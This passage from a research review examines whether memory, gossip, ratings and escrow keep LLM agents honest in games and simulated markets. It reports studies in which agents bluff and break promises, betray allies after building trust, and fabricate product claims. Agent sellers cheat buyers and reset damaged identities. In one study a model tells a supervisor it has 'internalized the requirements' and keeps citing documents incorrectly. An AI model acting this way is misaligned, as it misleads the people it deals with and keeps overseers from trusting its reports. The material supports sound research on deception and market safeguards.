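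Populations that run on a single model have a further advantage because their members are likely to interpret praise and criticism in the same way. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that models largely agree when they judge how someone treated a person of good reputation, but differ when that person has a bad reputation. A mixed population could therefore disagree about the cases where context matters most. One model might praise an agent for refusing to cooperate with a cheat, while another might condemn it.

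ALIGN's log holds at most 36 messages, so an agent can read all of them and notice when a gossiper contradicts everyone else. For larger populations, Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would keep the prompt short, but the agent would also need the gossipers' records to judge whether to believe their messages.

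## Do LLM agents lie less when broken promises are remembered?

Most of the experiments on records and gossip measured defection rather than lying. To test whether memory makes agents more truthful, researchers need to compare groups where agents can see whether others' earlier statements were true with groups where they can't. Bhandary and colleagues did this in their game of resources and war by switching a record of truthfulness on and off.

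### A record that can be switched off

The twenty GPT-5 mini agents each have about five neighbours and play for up to 40 turns. In every turn an agent builds industry or weapons and may attack one neighbour. If it has more weapons than its target, it captures some of the target's industry, and an agent with no industry left is out of the game. Weapons and polluting industry also wear down a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. (The prompt falsely tells agents that they can restore the biosphere, because the researchers also wanted to study misleading environmental information.)

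Besides the record, the researchers could switch on a statement in the prompt that lying is allowed. They matched about 18,700 declarations of planned attacks to what the agents did on the following turn and sorted them into five types:

| Type | Declaration | What the agent then did | Counted as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | Did not attack | No |
| Honest threat | Attack on A | Attacked A | No |
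| Bluff | Attack on A | Did not attack | Yes |
| Diversion | Attack on A | Attacked B | Yes |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked A | Yes |

By this measure, 44% of declarations were false when agents weren't given permission to lie, and 65% when they were. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. The record of truthfulness left the overall rate about the same, though it reduced backstabs, which were already rare.

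Whether a bluff is a lie depends on what the agent was planning. If it never intended to attack, the threat was a lie, even if nobody got hurt. But agents declare a turn ahead, before they know how the current turn's building and fighting will end. If the target has more weapons by then, calling off the attack is a sensible change of mind. Some diversions, and perhaps even some backstabs, are also changes of mind. The experiment didn't ask agents for their plans, so the 44% measures how unreliable the declarations were, and the share of deliberate lies is unknown.

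An honest reputation also does little for an agent in this game, because the agents don't trade and so can't refuse to do business with a liar. An agent planning an attack has no reason to want its victim to believe the warning. A reputation for keeping the peace could help more, because neighbours who trust an agent may see less need to arm against it. This might be why backstabs fell. The experiment is therefore a weak test of reputation in a market, where a seller's honesty can bring in customers.

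The record had a clearer effect on the shared resource. When agents did not have permission to lie, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54%, and the share of agents that survived rose from 26% to 32%. When they had permission, these shares rose from 46% to 61% and from 40% to 47%. The share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero, but the 18,700 declarations can come from only a few dozen runs, so the difference is only a handful of runs.

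It isn't clear why the record helped. It contained nothing about resource use, and neither the number of attacks nor the lie rate changed much. When agents had permission to lie, more of the biosphere also stayed intact and more agents survived, even though the permission raised the lie rate by 21 percentage points. This is another sign that most of these lies were fairly harmless.

### Ten rounds of announcements

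In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues studied how lying changes as agents gain experience with each other. Groups of five agents, all running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick, played each of six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and updated their notes on how much they trusted each other.

Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and game, agents broke 70% of their announcements in the first round and 44% in the last. The average hides four different patterns, shown here with the share of broken announcements:

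| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Stays high | Llama, bar game | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Falls quickly | Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Falls quickly | GPT-5.2, public goods game | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Falls quickly | Claude, public goods game | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
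| Falls gradually | Claude, fishing game | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Falls gradually | Llama, weakest-link game | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Rises | GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

(In the bar game, going out pays only if fewer than half of the agents go. In the weakest-link game, effort is costly and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.)

Claude became honest after the first round of the diner's dilemma, but it did not become more cooperative. In the first round, its agents all announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. From the second round on, they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it. They earned almost exactly 2 points each in every round, which is what agents get when all five order the expensive dish.

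The public goods game shows that lying can fall with or without a rise in cooperation. Each agent starts with 5 tokens, and the group shares 1.5 times what its members contribute, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2's groups earned an average of 5.03 in the last round, so they contributed only about 0.06 tokens each, but they had become honest about giving almost nothing. Claude's groups became both more honest and more generous, with average contributions rising from nothing in the first round to about 2.1 tokens in the last.

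In the weakest-link game, Claude agents promised the maximum effort and delivered it every time, including in the first round, when they had no notes on each other. An agent in that game gains nothing by breaking such a promise if the others keep theirs, so agents can be honest without caring about reputation.

### Did memory cause the decline?

*When Agents Lie* has no control group without trust notes, but its first round is a reasonable substitute. In the published prompts, only the notes carry over between rounds, so agents without them would see the same prompt every time and should behave much as they did in the first round. From the first round to the last, the rate of broken announcements fell by at least 10 percentage points in ten of the 18 combinations and rose by at least that much in one.

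So the notes probably did reduce lying overall, but agents may not have kept their word to protect their reputations. The prompts never tell agents how many rounds remain or that the others are keeping notes on them. An agent could guess from its own notes that the others keep them too, but a simpler explanation is that lying no longer achieved anything. After the first round of the diner's dilemma, Claude agents gave each other the lowest trust score, 1 out of 5. An agent with such notes knows that everyone has just lied and that nobody is likely to believe the next announcement, so it may as well tell the truth.

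Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting agents in every group keep notes on one another, but telling only some groups that other agents will see the notes about them. If reputation matters, the agents told this should lie less. Varying how many rounds the notes cover would also help, as Liu and colleagues did with past moves in their study of cooperation.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues found that nine models broke 56.6% of their promises on average in one-shot games. That rate can't replace the missing group without memory or be compared with the 44% or the 70%, because the models were different and the experimenters assigned the promises, including many that a payoff-maximising agent would never choose.

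That study does give an idea of which promises models break. On average, the models broke their promises in 73% of cases where an agent could gain without harming the group, and in 38% of cases where the gain came at the group's expense. The two kinds of opportunity arose in different games, so concern for others may not be the only reason for the gap.

### An honest exploiter earns trust

Trust notes did little to protect agents in groups that mixed models. When Shi and colleagues grouped one Claude agent with four Llama agents and had it announce last, Claude earned 5.54 points a round in the diner's dilemma and the Llama agents earned 1.98 each. Only 15% of Claude's announcements were false, so it usually told the others that it would order the expensive dish, which they would help pay for. The Llama agents' average trust in Claude rose from 2.9 in the first five rounds to 4.2 in the last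 five.

The Llama agents kept paying for Claude's dinner, but they were using the scale as instructed. The prompt defines a score of 5 as "reliably follows through", and Claude did. Their notes measured how well its orders matched what it had said.

A single Llama agent among four agents of another model also did badly. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 points a round with GPT-5.2, whose agents earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 with Claude, whose agents earned 2.62. Ordering the expensive dish would have earned it at least 2 points every round. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned even less, 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude.

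Shi and colleagues think the models interpret announcements differently. Llama seems to treat an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own order to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as talk they may ignore. If neither side changes its interpretation, the one that takes promises literally keeps losing. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

This explanation fits the games with GPT-5.2, where 79% of the majority's announcements were false, better than the games with Claude, where only 14% of the Claude agents' announcements were false. When the other four order expensive, a Llama agent nets 2 points by also ordering expensive and −1.80 by ordering cheap. Its average of 0.02 therefore implies that it ordered cheap about half the time, even though the Claude agents were usually telling it the truth. Llama agents also tended to order cheap among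 themselves, so a general habit may explain this better than misplaced trust.

Either way, a more accurate record of broken promises wouldn't have solved Llama's problem, because Llama needed to track what the others ordered and change its own order in response.

### When the rules call for deception

Hidden-role games show what agents can do with a reputation when they have to deceive. Avalon is a party game in which a minority of evil players pretends to be on the side of the good ones. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games of it with GPT-5.1 agents. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions and two evil players try to stop them. The players debate and vote on who joins each mission, and an evil player on the team can secretly make it fail. The good side needs three successful missions. (Even then, evil can still win by identifying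 Merlin, a good player who knows who the evil players are.)

After each game the software reveals all the roles, and in most games each agent writes notes on the others to use in the next one. For a series of 50 games with the same five agents, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes. The two agents with the most praise after 20 games went on to receive 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 received by the two with the least praise. The difference was 38% excluding the times they picked themselves.

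However, these reputations contained little useful information. All five agents ran on the same model, and the software drew the roles at random before every game, so a good reputation didn't make an agent any less likely to be evil next time. Agents used "straightforward" almost only for players who had been good in that game (for one player, 27 times when good and never when evil), so an agent may have earned a better reputation just by drawing good roles early. Some agents noticed the danger, and in game 35 one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

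Ellawela also compared 60 games with memory to 60 without, using groups of five to ten. Evil won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. Memory may have made deception a little less successful, but the difference could be due to chance, and win rates don't show how often anyone lied.

Some evil players let early missions succeed to gain trust and then sabotaged later ones, like the enemy in Sobel's theory of credibility. This happened in 9 of 12 games (75%) when the agents reasoned at medium or high effort, and in 27 of 76 (36%) at low effort. It is too early to conclude that more reasoning always makes agents more patient deceivers, because there were only six games at each of the two higher settings, and the strategy appeared in five games at medium effort and four at high.

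These games measure how well agents lie when instructed to, not whether they are willing to lie. An evil player can hardly win if it admits its role, and its prompt includes the instruction to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy". The result is still relevant to marketplaces, because a dishonest principal could give a trading agent similar instructions. The agent could then behave well until it had built up enough trust to exploit.

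*So Long Sucker*, a forum post, describes 162 games run in January 2026 in which four models competed and a player had to betray its allies at some point to win. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and later declared the bank closed. The model won 9% of the short games and 90% of the longer ones.

When Gemini played only against copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank. The copies followed an agreed rotation, and each won about a quarter of the games. The post concludes that Gemini exploits weaker models and cooperates with its equals. That is possible, but copies of one model may just find it easier to agree on a rule. The 90% figure also overstates Gemini's skill, since some of its opponents played poorly. Kimi K2, for example, had trouble keeping track of the state of the game.

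### A supervisor that remembers

Deception also appears in tasks that don't call for it. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up. A supervisor agent reviewed each attempt, gave feedback and kept a trust score between −1 and 1. It could see recent exchanges in full and summaries of older ones. Random events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they got a report within two weeks. Afterwards, another model read the whole history and marked the interactions it considered deceptive.

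The share of deceptive interactions ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324, and the models deceived mostly by making up information. The supervisor trusted the more deceptive models less, so its scores at least partly reflected their honesty.

But losing the supervisor's trust didn't reliably make the models more honest. They often ignored its feedback, and small departures from the instructions sometimes grew into fabrication, which Xu and colleagues call a "chain of deception". In one case the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a specific identifier when it cited documents. Gemini eventually claimed to have "internalized the requirements" but kept citing incorrectly.

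The supervisor had a memory in every run, so the study can't show whether the models would have lied more to one without a memory. The supervisor also had few ways to act on its distrust. It could criticise the work and ask for another attempt, up to three per task, but it couldn't dismiss the agent or give the job to a competitor. A real client could do both, and might get more honest work as a result.

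Some of the interactions marked as deceptive may also have been honest mistakes. Language models often invent facts without any sign of a plan to mislead, and the auditing model had to judge from the text alone. This makes GPT-4o's deception rate of 64% hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues contrast it with 29% on DeceptionBench, which does not involve long projects, and see the difference as evidence that long interactions bring out deception. But the tasks and scoring also differ, so the length of the interaction may not be the cause.

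One experiment directly tested whether a longer history helps detect deception. An auditor that could see everything up to a given point found 7.1% more deceptive instances than one that saw only the step right after each event. Some of the additional cases were omissions or false statements made several turns after the event that created the pressure.

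## Do buyer ratings keep LLM sellers honest?

Unlike the supervisor in the consulting study, buyers in a market can switch sellers, so bad ratings should cost a dishonest seller money. Lei and colleagues studied whether this pressure keeps LLM sellers honest in TruthMarketTwin, their simulated market for goods whose quality is hidden from buyers.

Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Each round, a seller gets $18 for production and decides how many good and poor products to make and how to advertise them. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's past thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They choose what to buy, then discover the true quality and rate each purchase. The platform fixes the prices, so sellers can't compete on price, but they can erase their ratings by re-entering the market as a new brand.

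In one version of the market, a seller that advertises a product as good can also back the claim with a truth warrant, an $8 deposit held in escrow. If the product turns out to be poor, the buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If the claim is true, the seller gets the deposit back. Three large studies of a similar arrangement on social media, reported in *Truth warrants*, found that users shared better-quality news when they could take financial responsibility for its accuracy.

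### When cheating stops paying

The payoffs for a single product are:

| | Cost to make | Price | Value to buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, sold as good | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Poor, sold as poor | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Poor, sold as good | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |
| Poor, sold as good, escrow lost | $2 | $8 | $4 | −$2 | $3 |

Suppose buyers successfully challenge a share p of the false claims that carry escrow. Such a claim then earns the seller 6 − 8p on average, while an honest sale of a good product earns 4. Cheating therefore earns less than honesty if buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of these claims (p > 1/4). Buyers have a strong incentive to challenge, since a cheated buyer who challenges successfully spends $1 and gets $8.

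That threshold compares single sales. But poor products are cheaper to make, so $18 pays for either nine poor products or four good ones and one poor one. If deposits don't use up the production budget, nine false claims earn 54 − 72p, compared with $17 for the mixed batch sold honestly. By this calculation, buyers have to challenge just over half of the false claims to make honesty more profitable.

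Another, bigger loophole is that escrow is optional, and nobody can challenge a claim without it. A cheat can advertise without a deposit and keep the $6, unless buyers avoid unbacked claims. If buyers avoid them, honest sellers will back their claims and cheats can't afford to, so buyers can tell from the deposit whom to believe. This would work even in the last round, because a cheat loses the deposit straight away.

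### Ratings alone and ratings with escrow

Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times. The table gives averages per run, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 (21.5) | 14.0 (9.4) |
| Honest sales of good products | 216.0 (46.0) | 364.6 (15.6) |
| All sales | 357.0 (33.5) | 461.6 (30.9) |
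| Buyers' total gain | $776 (259) | $1,485 (72) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 (47) | $1,625 (38) |

The market with escrow did better on every measure and varied less from run to run. There were only five runs, but the differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The deposits may not have made lying unprofitable. In both markets, buyers bought every product that sellers listed. They had $600 a round between them, and everything on offer in the ratings-only market cost about $240, so they never had to choose. A false claim without escrow therefore still earned $6. The 14 deceptive sales in the escrow market earned $84, exactly $6 each, so apparently no cheat lost a deposit. (The researchers may instead have calculated profits from the sales counts and left out the penalties.) Sellers may have been reacting to their prompt, which explained the deposits and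 included a worked example of a cheat losing one.

The drop in deceptive sales accounts for only $127 of the buyers' $709 gain, and nearly all the rest came from the 149 additional good products. Sellers spent about 64% of their production money in the ratings-only market and 92% in the market with escrow. The paper doesn't explain why they spent more with escrow. The reason matters because a rule can get sellers to produce more without making them honest.

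The ratings gave sellers even less incentive to be honest than the deposits did. Everything sold at a fixed price, so a bad rating never cost a seller anything. A seller could have made nine false claims every round and earned $54, three times what honesty paid. Yet only 13% of sales were deceptive. The sellers may have believed the statement in their prompt that a higher rating may attract more buyers, or GPT-4o may be somewhat reluctant to lie whether or not anyone rates it. The study had no market without ratings for comparison, so it can't separate these explanations or show how much deception the ratings prevented.

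Buying everything made sense because more than 80% of the products advertised as good were good, and a buyer comes out ahead if more than half are. Buyers with less money would have had to choose between sellers, which is when ratings should start to matter. Lei and colleagues plan to test a market with such buyers.

### Did the interviews suggest the cheating?

To find out what sellers intended, the researchers interviewed each one every round in the ratings-only market. The answers didn't go into the seller's memory, so they couldn't affect its later behaviour. The interviews covered five ways to exploit a rating system:

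| Tactic | Sellers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Sell poor products in the final round | 100% |
| Reset a damaged identity | 63% |
| Sell poor products at the start, before buyers know anything | 43% |
| Cut prices to build up a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Cheat while ratings are delayed | 16% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit these weaknesses autonomously. But the interviewer came up with the tactics. Each question described an opportunity and offered two answers, one of which was to take it. The question about identities told every seller that it had many negative reviews because of its past fraud, whatever its actual record. Another asked about cutting prices, which sellers in this market can't do. The answers therefore show what GPT-4o picks from a menu and leave open whether it would have thought of the tactic. (Still, the sellers didn't just agree to everything, or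 the figures would not range from 16% to 100%.)

The sellers' actions are more informative. They always knew which round was the last, and if all ten had switched to poor products, they could have made 90 of them in that round. In the runs used for the comparison with escrow, they made 48 poor products in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round. They may have sold more of these dishonestly towards the end, since they dwelt more on deception when reasoning about false listings in rounds eight to ten. But they did not rush to make poor products in the way a unanimous answer would suggest.

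Sellers used the option to re-enter in about 11 of the 100 turns in each run, but the prompt had listed re-entry among the available actions and described it as a way to refresh a brand's reputation.

The same set of results gives 131.6 deceptive listings per run, 26% of the total, but the comparison with escrow gives 45.8 for what appears to be the same ratings-only market. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than the effect of escrow.

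### Bad news for sellers

People are more likely to commit fraud when they are short of money, so the researchers also put the sellers under pressure. At the start of a run, they posted an alarming message in a channel where sellers could talk to each other. The message was about higher platform fees, competitors cutting prices by 18% to 25%, or an $8,400 loan payment due within a week.

| Message | Deceptive sales, ratings only | Deceptive sales, ratings and escrow |
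|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Escrow nearly eliminated deception under two of the messages but made little difference under the price-war message. Lei and colleagues suggest that escrow is weakest when falling prices reduce the profit from honest sales. That could well be true in a real market, but in this one the price war existed only in the message, and an honest sale of a good product still earned $4. With five runs and standard deviations of around 7 sales, the result could also be partly noise.

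The drop in the first column is more surprising because pressure was supposed to encourage fraud. With ratings alone, deceptive sales fell under pressure from 45.8 to fewer than 10, a drop at least as large as the one escrow produced. One obvious difference is the channel, where sellers who discuss their plans might persuade each other to be honest or might copy the first plan posted. But the experiment added the channel and the bad news together, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether sellers could also communicate in the runs without a message. A run with the channel and no bad news would be an easy way to test whether the channel caused the drop.

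### Human buyers notice a missing deposit

In theory, escrow works because buyers avoid claims without it, but the buyers in TruthMarketTwin did not avoid any claims. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested the idea on 250 people over about 5,000 rounds of sales. They report that the selling agents were deceptive and that staked claims limited the deception. Lei and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that study, describe it as a market with LLM sellers and human buyers, and say that escrow raised honest sellers' profits.

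However, the sellers may not have chosen to deceive. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper from the same team, also has 250 human buyers and 5,208 rounds, and its sellers are bots that follow fixed strategies. One is always honest, one always cheats, and another, called the politician, sells good products for two rounds and then poor ones until somebody buys. If the two papers describe the same experiment, as they probably do given the matching numbers, the researchers scripted the lies, and the study can't show whether a language model would have lied without a script.

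Half of the human buyers saw only ratings, and the other half also saw which claims were backed by escrow deposits. With ratings held equal, an estimated 37% of listings sold in the ratings-only market, compared with 49% of backed listings and 19% of unbacked ones in the market with escrow. Buyers evidently took a missing deposit as a warning, and this reaction makes escrow a deterrent. Over seven rounds, backed products also made their first sale about three rounds sooner than unbacked ones, so a deposit may help newcomers that have no ratings yet.

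The working paper describes escrow as nearly twice as effective as reputation, but it compares the effect of having escrow with that of one unit of net rating (upvotes minus downvotes). If the analysis used that count directly, two more upvotes would raise sales about as much as escrow, a much weaker claim than the paper's wording suggests.

Buyers were also worse off overall in the market with escrow. Backed products cost $12 instead of $10, buyers had no extra money to spend, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some people also challenged true claims, hoping to win the deposit, and lost their fee. In TruthMarketTwin, escrow didn't raise the price, which is one reason its buyers could keep the full benefit.

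### When the buyer can't judge the service

Buyers in these markets learn the true quality right after the purchase, so they can at least rate it accurately. With credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatments, the customer may never be able to judge the quality. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play a market game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter used with human subjects in 2011.

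Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth $10. The expert knows which problem it is and chooses between a major treatment, which costs the expert $6 and always works, and a minor one, which costs $2 and solves only small problems. Customers who don't go to an expert get $1.60.

An expert can cheat by giving the minor treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the major treatment for a small one (overtreatment), or charging for the major treatment after giving the minor one (overcharging). Customers can detect undertreatment because the problem remains. But a customer whose problem is solved and who pays the higher price can't tell whether they needed the major treatment, or even received it.

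In the repeated version, the same agents play 16 rounds, and Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets per condition. In half of the conditions, experts keep their names, so customers can recognise one that treated them badly. In the others, the software shuffles the names every round, which provides a proper comparison group without reputation. However, reputation here is only each customer's private memory, as there are no public ratings. The researchers also varied the goal the prompt gave experts. The table shows how often experts cheated the customers who came to them.

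| Experts | Undertreatment, names shuffled | Undertreatment, names kept | Overcharging, names shuffled | Overcharging, names kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated aim | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Lasting names made people more honest on both counts. Among the GPT-5.1 experts, lasting names sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, mostly by a small amount, while the stated aim had a very large effect. People cheated often but not always, whereas the agents cheated almost always or almost never, depending on a sentence in the prompt. A principal who wants its agent to cheat would leave out the sentence about fairness.

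The jump in overcharging from 62% to 100% probably has more to do with which experts the customers picked than with a change in the experts' behavior. Erlei and Meub also recorded what each expert would have done for every customer, including those who went elsewhere. By that measure, keeping their names made the experts with no stated aim slightly more honest. They planned to undertreat about 6 percentage points less often and to overcharge about 2 points less often.

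Customers gave experts little reason to change, because they chose mostly by price and kept buying when prices were low enough, even from experts that had cheated them. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, the four customers together earned $55 over 16 rounds if names were kept and $160 if names were shuffled, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never buying.

That gap is attributable to luck rather than to lasting names. Those experts undertreated every customer with a big problem in both conditions, and the average price differed by only 16 cents. However, the reported averages imply that at least two thirds of the paying customers had small problems when names were shuffled, compared with about half when they were kept. Differences in income between these conditions are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reputation.

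Choosing by price also concentrated the market. An expert with any customers had about three of them on average when GPT-5.1 had no stated aim, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment. Prices were lower too, at $4.66 instead of $5.35 with shuffled names. (The human experts could also earn $1.60 by staying out, which the agents couldn't, so the two markets weren't quite identical.)

A careful customer can use an expert's prices to infer which treatment the expert has an incentive to provide. Suppose a rule against overcharging makes experts charge for the treatment they actually give. An expert that asks $3 for the minor treatment and $7 for the major one makes $1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. If it asks $3 and $5, it loses money on every major treatment, so the customer should expect the minor one. GPT-5.1 customers ignored these incentives. With shuffled names,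 the rule raised the human market's efficiency, the share of possible gains achieved, from 13% to 34%. With GPT-5.1 experts that had no stated aim, efficiency fell from 47% to 9%.

Liability had a much clearer effect. Erlei and Meub tested it by requiring experts to solve the customer's problem in one-shot markets, 50 per condition. Without any rule, no customer hired an expert with no stated aim, and those experts planned to undertreat and overcharge every time. With liability, every customer took part. Experts still took most of the gain by charging about $8 for either treatment, which left customers with $2, slightly more than if they had stayed out.

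This success is partly due to the software, which made undertreatment impossible. A real court or platform can only act after undertreatment occurs, and Erlei and Meub point out that it often can't prove that an expert was fraudulent or negligent.

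## Can a rating penalty deter lies that the platform cannot check?

Escrow, in the form Lei and colleagues tested, deters false claims only if somebody can prove them false. A marketplace with hundreds of thousands of listings usually can't check each one. It does receive complaints, but some come from buyers who got what the seller described. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang and colleagues tested whether a platform can discourage lies using only these complaints, by lowering the ratings of sellers that receive too many.

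The simulated markets used real catalogues from 3,350 brands. Each merchant agent ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. It saw its rivals' listings and could add claims to its own. The fabrication rate is the share of those added claims that were unsupported.

### Asking merchants to be honest

Even when a fixed instruction told models to list only genuine attributes, fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80% under pressure to outsell rivals. Changing the wording helped little. Yang and colleagues tried six versions, including a polite request, a strict ban, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. When the prompt made beating competitors the only objective, fabrication ranged from 43% to 93% with an honesty instruction and from 82% to 99% without one. The most effective version warned that unsupported claims lead to complaints and a lower reputation. With this warning,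 the rate was 43% for Gemini and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, but 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma.

However, these prompts contain conflicting instructions. One version of the competitive pressure includes an instruction to ignore "generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the request for honesty. Merchants rarely fabricated when their product had few direct competitors. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), six models answered a buyer's factual questions about a product, with no rival sellers. An honesty instruction kept misleading and false answers below 5%, even for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models that fabricated most in the competitive market. So these models can follow an honesty instruction, but a principal can easily override it.

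Newer models also overclaim, though most do so less. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote descriptions of real data tools, and buying agents chose between the tools. The prompt told sellers only to get their tool chosen more often, and there were no ratings. Each seller saw a sample of its tool's output. By the last round, Gemini 3.8 Flash's descriptions averaged 3.3 to 4.7 claims that the sample contradicted, while the other four models' descriptions averaged at most 0.8. On the Amazon tools, Gemini's claims reduced the buying agents' success rate from 89% to about 30%, close to what they would get by choosing at random. The sellers weren't told to be honest, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed such an instruction.

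Lying also attracted buyers in Yang and colleagues' market, where four LLM buyers chose between an honest listing and a listing for the same product with invented features. Llama chose the dishonest listing almost every time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini did so at least 95% of the time. Gemma chose it 80% of the time when it had one invented feature, and more often when it had several. The buyers saw only listings and prices, so they had no reason to doubt the extra features. A seller's rating could give buyers a reason to doubt them.

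### Turning complaints into a penalty

Yang and colleagues call their rating rule CARP. It gives each seller a reputation r between 0 and 1. If a fraction f of the claims a merchant adds are false, the share of buyers it misleads is

H = b(r) × f,

where b(r) is the seller's exposure, the share of buyers it reaches, which rises with its reputation. The platform can't observe f or H. It sees only the complaint rate,

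D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + ε.

Here p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, p_false is the chance that any other buyer complains, and ε is random variation. The platform then applies the penalty

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ (lambda) sets how much harsher it is for highly rated sellers. The tolerance τ (tau) is the highest complaint rate a seller can have without being penalized. Reputation also recovers on its own at a rate ρ (rho), so a seller's new reputation is its old one plus the recovery minus the penalty P, kept between 0 and 1.

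The tolerance protects honest sellers. A seller that misleads nobody still gets complaints at the rate p_false, and without a tolerance it would be penalized for them every round. CARP sets the tolerance, τ, a little above p_false. By letting small lies go unpunished, it avoids most of the punishment of innocent firms that Green and Porter's cartel needed.

The penalty grows with a seller's reputation r because the probability of detecting a lie, p_det, falls as r rises in the model. A flat penalty would therefore deter the most trusted sellers about 4.6 times less than those with no reputation. Multiplying the penalty by 1 + λr, with λ at about 3.6, offsets this because the factor rises from 1 to about 4.6.

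Take two sellers with a reputation of 0.8. The paper's false-complaint rate is 5% and its λ is 3.6, and suppose that τ is 6.25% and c is 1. About 5% of the honest seller's buyers complain, which is within the tolerance, so it loses nothing. The other seller reaches 80% of buyers and half of its added claims are false, so it misleads 40% of them. If 30% of misled buyers complain, the complaint rate is

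D = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.15.

This is 0.0875 above the tolerance. Multiplying that excess by 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 3.88 gives a penalty of 0.34, so the seller's reputation falls from 0.8 to 0.46 before any recovery. Without the reputation factor, the penalty would have been 0.09.

This tolerance would protect small sellers less, because their complaint rates vary more by chance. An honest merchant with 20 sales exceeds 6.25% whenever two or more buyers complain, which happens in about 26% of rounds. An honest merchant with 1,000 sales exceeds it in only about 4% of rounds. The platform also has to know the normal rate of false complaints, which probably differs between products such as shoes and phone chargers. If the true rate for shoes were 8%, an honest shoe seller would lose reputation in most rounds. Yang and colleagues suggest adjusting the tolerance during operation as a next step.

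### How other rating rules compare

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with other rules in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds, using 30 random draws of the market. They measured consumer welfare as a loss equal to the harm to misled buyers plus the damage to honest sellers, so a rule can do badly by missing liars or by punishing honest sellers. CARP produced the highest welfare with all four models. The table shows how much of their sales honest sellers kept.

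| Rule | What it does | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores complaints | 100% |
| Flat penalty | Deducts 3 × D, with no tolerance | 91% |
| Beta reputation | Averages the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Recency-weighted average | Gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| Change detector | Penalises once excess complaints add up to a threshold | 96% |
| CARP without the tolerance | Penalises every complaint, more harshly at high reputation | 89% |
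| CARP | Penalises only complaints above the tolerance | 100% |

The Beta reputation rule, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, estimates the chance that a seller's next transaction will be honest. With p positive and n negative ratings, and no other information, the estimate is (p + 1)/(p + n + 2). A seller with 200 positive ratings scores 99.5%, and ten negative ratings in a row lower this only to 94.8%. If the seller had only ten positive ratings, the same ten negative ratings would lower the score from 91.7% to 50%. Established sellers can therefore cheat for some time before their scores fall much. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a later version that discards ratings far from the majority view. When most raters are dishonest, this version discards the honest ratings instead.

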